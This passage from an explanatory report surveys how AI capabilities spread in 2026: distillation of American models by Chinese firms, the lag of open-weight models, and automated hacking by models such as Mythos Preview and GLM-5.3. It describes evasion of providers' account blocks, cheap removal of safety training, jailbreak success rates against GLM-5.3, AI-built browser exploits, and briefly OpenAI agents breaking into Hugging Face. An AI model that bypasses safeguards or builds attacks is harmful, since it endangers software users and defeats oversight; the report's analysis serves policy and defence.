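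Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but can't stop it, because some improvements work on whatever chips a developer has. They cite DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on export-restricted H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better but took 30.8 million chip-hours on the superior H100. Part of that difference may be because Llama was trained inefficiently, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

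All these experiments are small. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated to about 10²², and Epoch AI cautions that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. There are also exceptions, such as research cited by Forethought in which filtering out poor training data helped small runs, but a developer with enough compute did best without any filtering.

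The handicap also affects fewer followers than it might seem. An H100 at full speed performs 10¹⁶ operations in ten seconds. The 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated took about 10²² operations, which a hundred such chips could perform in a day or two. Anyone able to rent a hundred chips can therefore get most of the transformer's historical advantage. Scale-dependence protects a leader mainly when an invention helps only in runs larger than a follower can afford, and no one knows how many such inventions remain.

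### A follower's three routes

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up for the gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models. A tenfold gap is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Each approach helps followers catch up only if it benefits them more than it benefits the leaders.

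Fast followers probably can't catch up through invention. Scarce compute pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has come up with notable methods, but testing ideas takes compute. Many inventions look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, while others look poor in small experiments and work at scale. A laboratory that can run only small experiments will misjudge both kinds. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

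Copying works better. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But the copier still has to work out the missing details and complete a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also copy, most easily from rivals who publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has probably not made experiments unnecessary.

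The remaining factor is the leaders' models, which mostly help the follower. In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal all these probabilities, so most followers use a simpler version. They send the teacher many questions, store the answers along with any visible reasoning, discard the bad answers, and train the student to reproduce the rest word by word.

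Distillation takes very little text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The training run in the first section's example, by comparison, used 17 trillion. A follower can therefore skip the slow process of discovering what a good answer looks like, although it still needs a capable base model.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models that Alibaba had already trained. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test in advanced science. Sizes include only the weights a model uses for each token.

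| Model | Size (billions of weights) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's skill on the easier mathematics but loses more than half of it on AIME. On the four-option science questions, it does little better than guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could retain the same broad abilities. Small models also tend to do badly on tasks that require recalling many facts, and a student may learn the style of a test without the general skill behind it.

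Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results and rewards success. Reinforcement learning seems necessary for reasoning well across many kinds of task, so followers still have to build the practice tasks and pay for the model's attempts at them. A model that only imitates another has no obvious way to surpass it.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill. The broad reduction is not quite enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The larger reduction for narrow skills is worrying for governments, because someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one such skill.

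### The quarrel over Chinese distillation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

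The advisory says the companies tried to hide who was making the requests. They spread them across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers whose systems strip out information about the customer. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. When a provider blocked one path, software automatically switched to another.

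In July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The American agencies accept that distillation is generally legitimate and useful, but they object to the scale, the deception and the breach of the providers' terms of use. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open-weight models, although the Chinese companies chose to publish those weights.

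Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since American officials and Chinese companies would both rather not credit the other's work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the U.S. agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate accusations against seven Chinese laboratories quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

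The two accounts may be closer than they sound. If Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving is fourfold, it covers about 60% of a tenfold gap in compute on a logarithmic scale. Distillation could then be the largest single reason for the Chinese companies' progress, but they would still have had to close the rest of the gap through their own engineering, published research or additional chips. The number of tokens can't show how much distillation helped, because a few billion well-chosen tokens may be more useful than a hundred billion ordinary ones.

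### Is access to a model a chokepoint?

The few companies that offer frontier models can see what their customers ask and close their accounts, so their services seem to be a chokepoint that could reinforce the controls on chips. Reuters points out that distillation could undercut those controls, since it lets Chinese developers build on the capabilities of their American rivals.

But each provider controls this chokepoint separately, so a follower needs only one of them to be careless. Providers also sell through cloud companies and resellers, who know more about the final customer than the providers do. A chip smuggler has to move enough hardware to fill a data centre, whereas distillation needs only a few billion tokens, which a follower can collect in small batches through thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers. A follower that is shut out altogether can still train on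 the outputs of open-weight models or on answers that other users have posted online, although this usually works less well.

Closing the distillation route would still delay followers. If distillation saves a follower a factor of four, losing it would set the follower back by about 15 months with other methods improving threefold a year, and by about 9 months with them improving sixfold. These rates are suitable because the estimates behind them mostly exclude distillation. The delay would be shorter if other methods are improving faster, or if the follower can find another teacher model.

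Providers can check identities more strictly, limit each customer's requests and look for patterns that suggest bulk collection of outputs. Each measure also burdens honest customers, some of whom send millions of requests for ordinary reasons. A provider can hide its model's written reasoning, which is among the most valuable material for training a student model, but users and outside researchers lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. If access becomes too inconvenient, customers can move to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

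The most effective measure is to keep the strongest models in-house or sell them only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists this among the limits on what followers can gain from distillation. It would cost the developer revenue, and defenders would not get the newest systems unless they were among the selected customers. The developer could still use the model to speed up its own research, so a measure meant to hold back foreign followers would also widen its lead over domestic ones.

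## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A developer can limit who uses its closed model, but this achieves little once an equally capable model is free to download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored about as well as the best closed model of 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both counts come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

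### Counting the months

Researchers measure an open-weight lag by taking an open model's score and counting the time since a closed model first reached it. Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and it will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

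A lag averaged over a whole period is therefore longer than the lag on release days. If a new best open model appeared every three months, the average would be about six weeks longer. Raschka's release-day figures since 2024 mostly fall between two and six months: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

These counts cover only the gaps that open models have already closed. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 on 3 December, and nobody knows how long open developers will take to reach that score. The counts also start from a closed model's public release, but its developer may already have had that model, or a better one, for months. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

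A lag in months doesn't show how much less an open model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests one way to convert it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla's fit to these data puts open models about 4.4 months behind, and has the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The best closed model could then handle tasks longer than the best open model's by a factor of

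2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about 7. If closed models had been doubling that figure every 3.9 months, the same lag in months would put the closed model ahead by a factor of 2.2. When progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### What the tests miss

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the best open-weight one when it came out in June. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with those of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

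| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

All three models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so a stronger model can't score much higher than a weaker one. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on its problems.

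PortBench may also separate the models more clearly just because it is harder. But Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI likewise reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

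### Reconciling the estimates

Two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag, both counted from its release date, differ by more than two and a half months because they use different tests and combine the results differently. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

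The main measurements of 2026 are as follows.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a composite index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 in June, on a composite index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day from January to May, on a composite index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
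| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on public and private tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in April | About 8 months |

Epoch AI's two figures come from the same data but use different tests for whether an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch finds the last time the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient test gives an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher gives six months.

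The stricter rule is close to Raschka's, so it is the better one to compare with Raschka's counts. Six months is still longer than most of those counts, partly because Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, not just release days. The six-month figure also matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. At release, the best open models usually appear to be two to four months behind on public indexes and six or more months behind on tests their developers haven't seen. If public tests overstate K3.1 Pro's abilities as much as they seem to have overstated GLM-5.2's, it was closer to five months behind at release than two.

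The lag also varies by skill. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 took first place in a contest for building web pages and scored within a point of the leader on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional work graded by experts, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means a grader would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these scores come from the developers. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and estimates for hacking range from four to seven months.

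Even a six-month lag is shorter than the catch-up formula suggests. Under that formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, whose methods improve tenfold a year, would trail by a year. But the formula assumes the follower's budget stays constant, while open developers have been raising theirs, and it omits the help they get from distillation.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Prediction*, published in June, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through open models' lags behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since summer 2024. The line implied that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind on that day. Raschka used a different index from the same company, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast, but the gap clearly hadn't closed.

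Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had already given a reason for doubt by repeating the calculation for all 18 of the company's benchmarks and indexes. The average lag was just under five months, with almost no trend. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it grew moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show open models catching up, even if they are falling further behind elsewhere.

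In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, object to drawing a single trend line for the gap. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because researchers design a test to separate the models of their day, then move on once developers have improved so much that it no longer does. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and, now, agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, and then the others work out what it did and catch up.

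Cloutier and colleagues ran a separate set of tests for each era and measured how long open models took to match that era's first closed model. The time halved from each era to the next. This is consistent with a flat average lag, because newer closed models have taken the lead by the time an open model matches the era's first one. But three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on the choice of era boundaries and models, which the researchers admit is subjective.

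In Epoch AI's own series, however, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla, by contrast, reports that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's forecast shows how unreliable such projections are. The evidence suggests that the lag is shrinking in coding and some kinds of agent work, but it shows no clear trend in general capability.

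### Why release is permanent

When a company finds a flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix. Once it has published the weights, it can only release a better version and hope people switch, because existing copies of the old one keep working.

In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China compared downloaded models with the Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers once bought from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A model is harder to trace than telecoms equipment because users can adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from.

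Removing the safeguards from a published model takes little time or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undo a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM's newest version at a few thousand dollars in compute; the higher cost is presumably because the model is far larger. Closed models often have separate programs that screen requests and answers as a second layer of protection, but someone who runs an open model privately can leave them out.

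Gomes points out that the experiment with ten examples also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. A ban on open weights would therefore solve only part of the problem. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples, refuse the job and withdraw the modified model, none of which is possible with a copy on a private machine.

### From a server to a gaming card

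The largest open-weight models still need powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, which few people own but a company or a determined criminal can also rent. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers reach similar abilities after a further delay.

Epoch AI most recently estimated that delay in August 2025, when it found that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Its memory limits the size of the model it can run. Of its roughly 30 gigabytes, the text in progress and other overheads take up nearly 9, and the rest can hold a model of roughly 40 billion weights if each weight is compressed to about half a byte. The average lag was six to seven and a half months on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and a little over twelve months on the fourth, in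 which people vote for the better of two answers.

The real delay is probably longer, because Epoch AI warns that developers are especially likely to tune small models to particular tests. The calculation also assumes short texts of about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 gigabytes of memory to hold them, which leaves room for only about 25 billion weights. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model for a single graphics card was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In June, GLM-5.2 had been nine points below the leader.

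One forecast suggests a slower spread than Epoch AI's figure. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card, would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. He called the forecast conservative. By CAISI's measure, closed models had reached that level in December 2025, so frontier capabilities would take about two years to reach a gaming card. That is still a short time to prepare for a dangerous capability that anyone can then use at home, unobserved.

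### Arguments for and against openness

Open models limit the prices and terms that the leading companies can set. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model at 60% of the price. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many developers, had open weights. This sample is skewed because it excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

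Open-weight models also let outsiders study and adapt them without asking the developer. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditing, privacy and control over one's own systems among the reasons for their growing use. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to anyone, and a security team can search its own code for flaws even if the makers of the best closed models won't accept it as a customer. Auditing has limits, however. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with a full account of its training data.

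Independence matters most to countries with no frontier developer of their own. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries, with nearly as many of these centres in China and the United States as in all other countries combined. A government that can't train a model can still download one and adapt it to its own language and laws. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) extends the argument to rich countries. In February 2026, the American government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan argues that a state that holds the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances. Grogan also claims that open models have reached the frontier. The measurements above contradict this, but the argument about dependence doesn't rely on it.

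The case against publishing a model's weights rests on the fact that they can't be recalled. A developer can usually correct a mistake in judging a closed model, but one who publishes weights has to be right about every dangerous use in advance, including uses that better tools will make possible later. Millions of users benefit from open weights, but a single misuser may be enough to cause the gravest harms. Most models so far have not been dangerous enough for this argument to be decisive. People on both sides could agree that it would be decisive for a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, but they disagree about how close such models are and whether tests would reveal the danger before release.

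They also disagree about what a restriction would achieve. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels and foreign suppliers, where nobody can observe them. The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but neither concerns people who have lost access to open weights. A simpler objection to restriction is that the best open models are Chinese. If the United States had banned the release of American weights in December 2026, the ban would have removed Ergo, which was six months behind the frontier, but not K3.1 Pro, which was three months behind.

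### What Washington decided

The American government considered restrictions during 2026 and mostly chose not to impose them. Mozilla, which has a stake in the outcome, writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the resulting voluntary review system would exempt open models.

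Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House's AI review applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials may extend it to open models after a breakthrough in capability. The exemption makes some sense while American open models are six months behind, since the government will already have tested closed models of similar ability. But a review before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the White House still hadn't published the review framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

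Support for American open models has been uneven. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that left out open-weight AI, as *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

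The House chairmen took up the same two aims in their November report. Their investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require companies to list the models inside their products, and build up an American open-weight alternative.

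The comparison with Huawei fits some of the chairmen's concerns better than others. A carrier depends on its equipment supplier for parts and updates. A company that has downloaded a model can run it indefinitely without contacting Beijing, but it depends on the developer for the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A few companies and one government thus control the supply of new open models, even though nobody controls the copies already in circulation. The chairmen's other concern, that a model may carry hidden behaviour which ordinary tests don't detect, applies however a company obtained the model.

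Most of these proposals concern where a model comes from, not whether its weights are open. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China and give companies a supplier they can sue. Amazon published Ergo's weights eleven days after the report came out. Anyone who downloads them can train away Ergo's safeguards as easily as those of a Chinese model.

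## A dangerous capability spreads: automated hacking in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could attack software without human help, and kept it off general sale. Developers could control access to this capability for 143 days, until 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of a model that was nearly as good at such attacks.

### From a restricted model to a free download

An exploit is code that attacks a program through a flaw, called a vulnerability. Building one used to take an expert a lot of time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes the company's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme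 called Project Glasswing. This let them look for flaws before attackers had a similar model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and went on public sale, with safeguards. CAISI later tested both models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. One of its tests, ExploitBench, presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far a model gets towards taking control. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a set of hard hacking puzzles. Both companies kept their models' weights private.

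Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get the model to help them. Jason Baker, a security consultant, told Axios that much of the AI-written malware then circulating wasn't very good.

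Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In joint testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. Nobody defends the simulated network, so the result shows only that K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems.

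On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 54% for GLM-5.3. Both models share the same base, so the whole gain came from post-training. Z.ai had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A developer can evidently add a dangerous skill in about two months without repeating the long initial training run that regulators find easiest to detect.

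For two weeks, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusal training, which costs about $1,200 to remove, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

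Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home. It has about 753 billion weights, and even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. An Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely load a moderately compressed version. Z.ai also lists Huawei's Ascend chips among the hardware that can run it, so users don't need chips covered by American licensing. Cornelißen thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied, since anyone with such hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. But a commercial provider can refuse a request or ban the customer.

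### How close the open model came

In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 failed all of them. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Z.ai, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if GLM-5.3 is dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a warning about open models with hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai largely agrees with its critics about the model's abilities. CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries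 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model.

The companies' competing interests matter more for the findings on safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Independent tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, offer some support for the GLM result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the tasks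 that involved building an exploit.

### Four months or seven

Several organisations have estimated how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for open models released in spring and early summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, bases its estimate on an index that combines many hacking tests.

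| Source | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 4 months |
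| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | Just under 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, as of October | Models from March and April | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag to different end dates. AISI measures from one model's release to the other's, but Epoch AI seems to count back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost two months. *The Epoch Brief* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Ending the count at the release of GLM-5.3's weights would give a lag of four to six months, similar to the other estimates. Some of Epoch AI's scores are also based on only a few tests.

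The lag also varies by type of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short problems that test a single skill, but nearly seven months behind on attacks that require a long series of steps. AISI has fewer of these longer tests and treats them as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

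When AISI published its estimate, open models had matched only the closed models of February and earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had mostly repeated it in building exploits. Closed models had improved further by October, when the best of them scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

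The capability also became cheaper as it spread. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimates $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A similar comparison gives $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before any open model could match Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it, so how much the programme protected them depends on the number of flaws fixed, which is bound to be smaller. Defenders might also have found some of the flaws without the programme. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own product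 beat Mythos in several tests.

Open models have helped defenders too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, guardrails prevented American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

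In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users hadn't yet patched. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often publish a repair, which reveals the flaw, before it reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could use that gap against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours to build, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped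 the work.

The low price does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. It spent a similar amount on Chrome, where every attack failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, then unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in an update on 27 October that should also make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

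Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in any plan to use a head start to repair flaws. Each repair reveals a flaw to attackers, so thousands of repairs give them thousands of chances to attack users who haven't updated yet. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 worked faster than that in the experiment. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

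### The October disclosures

In October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including flaws in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

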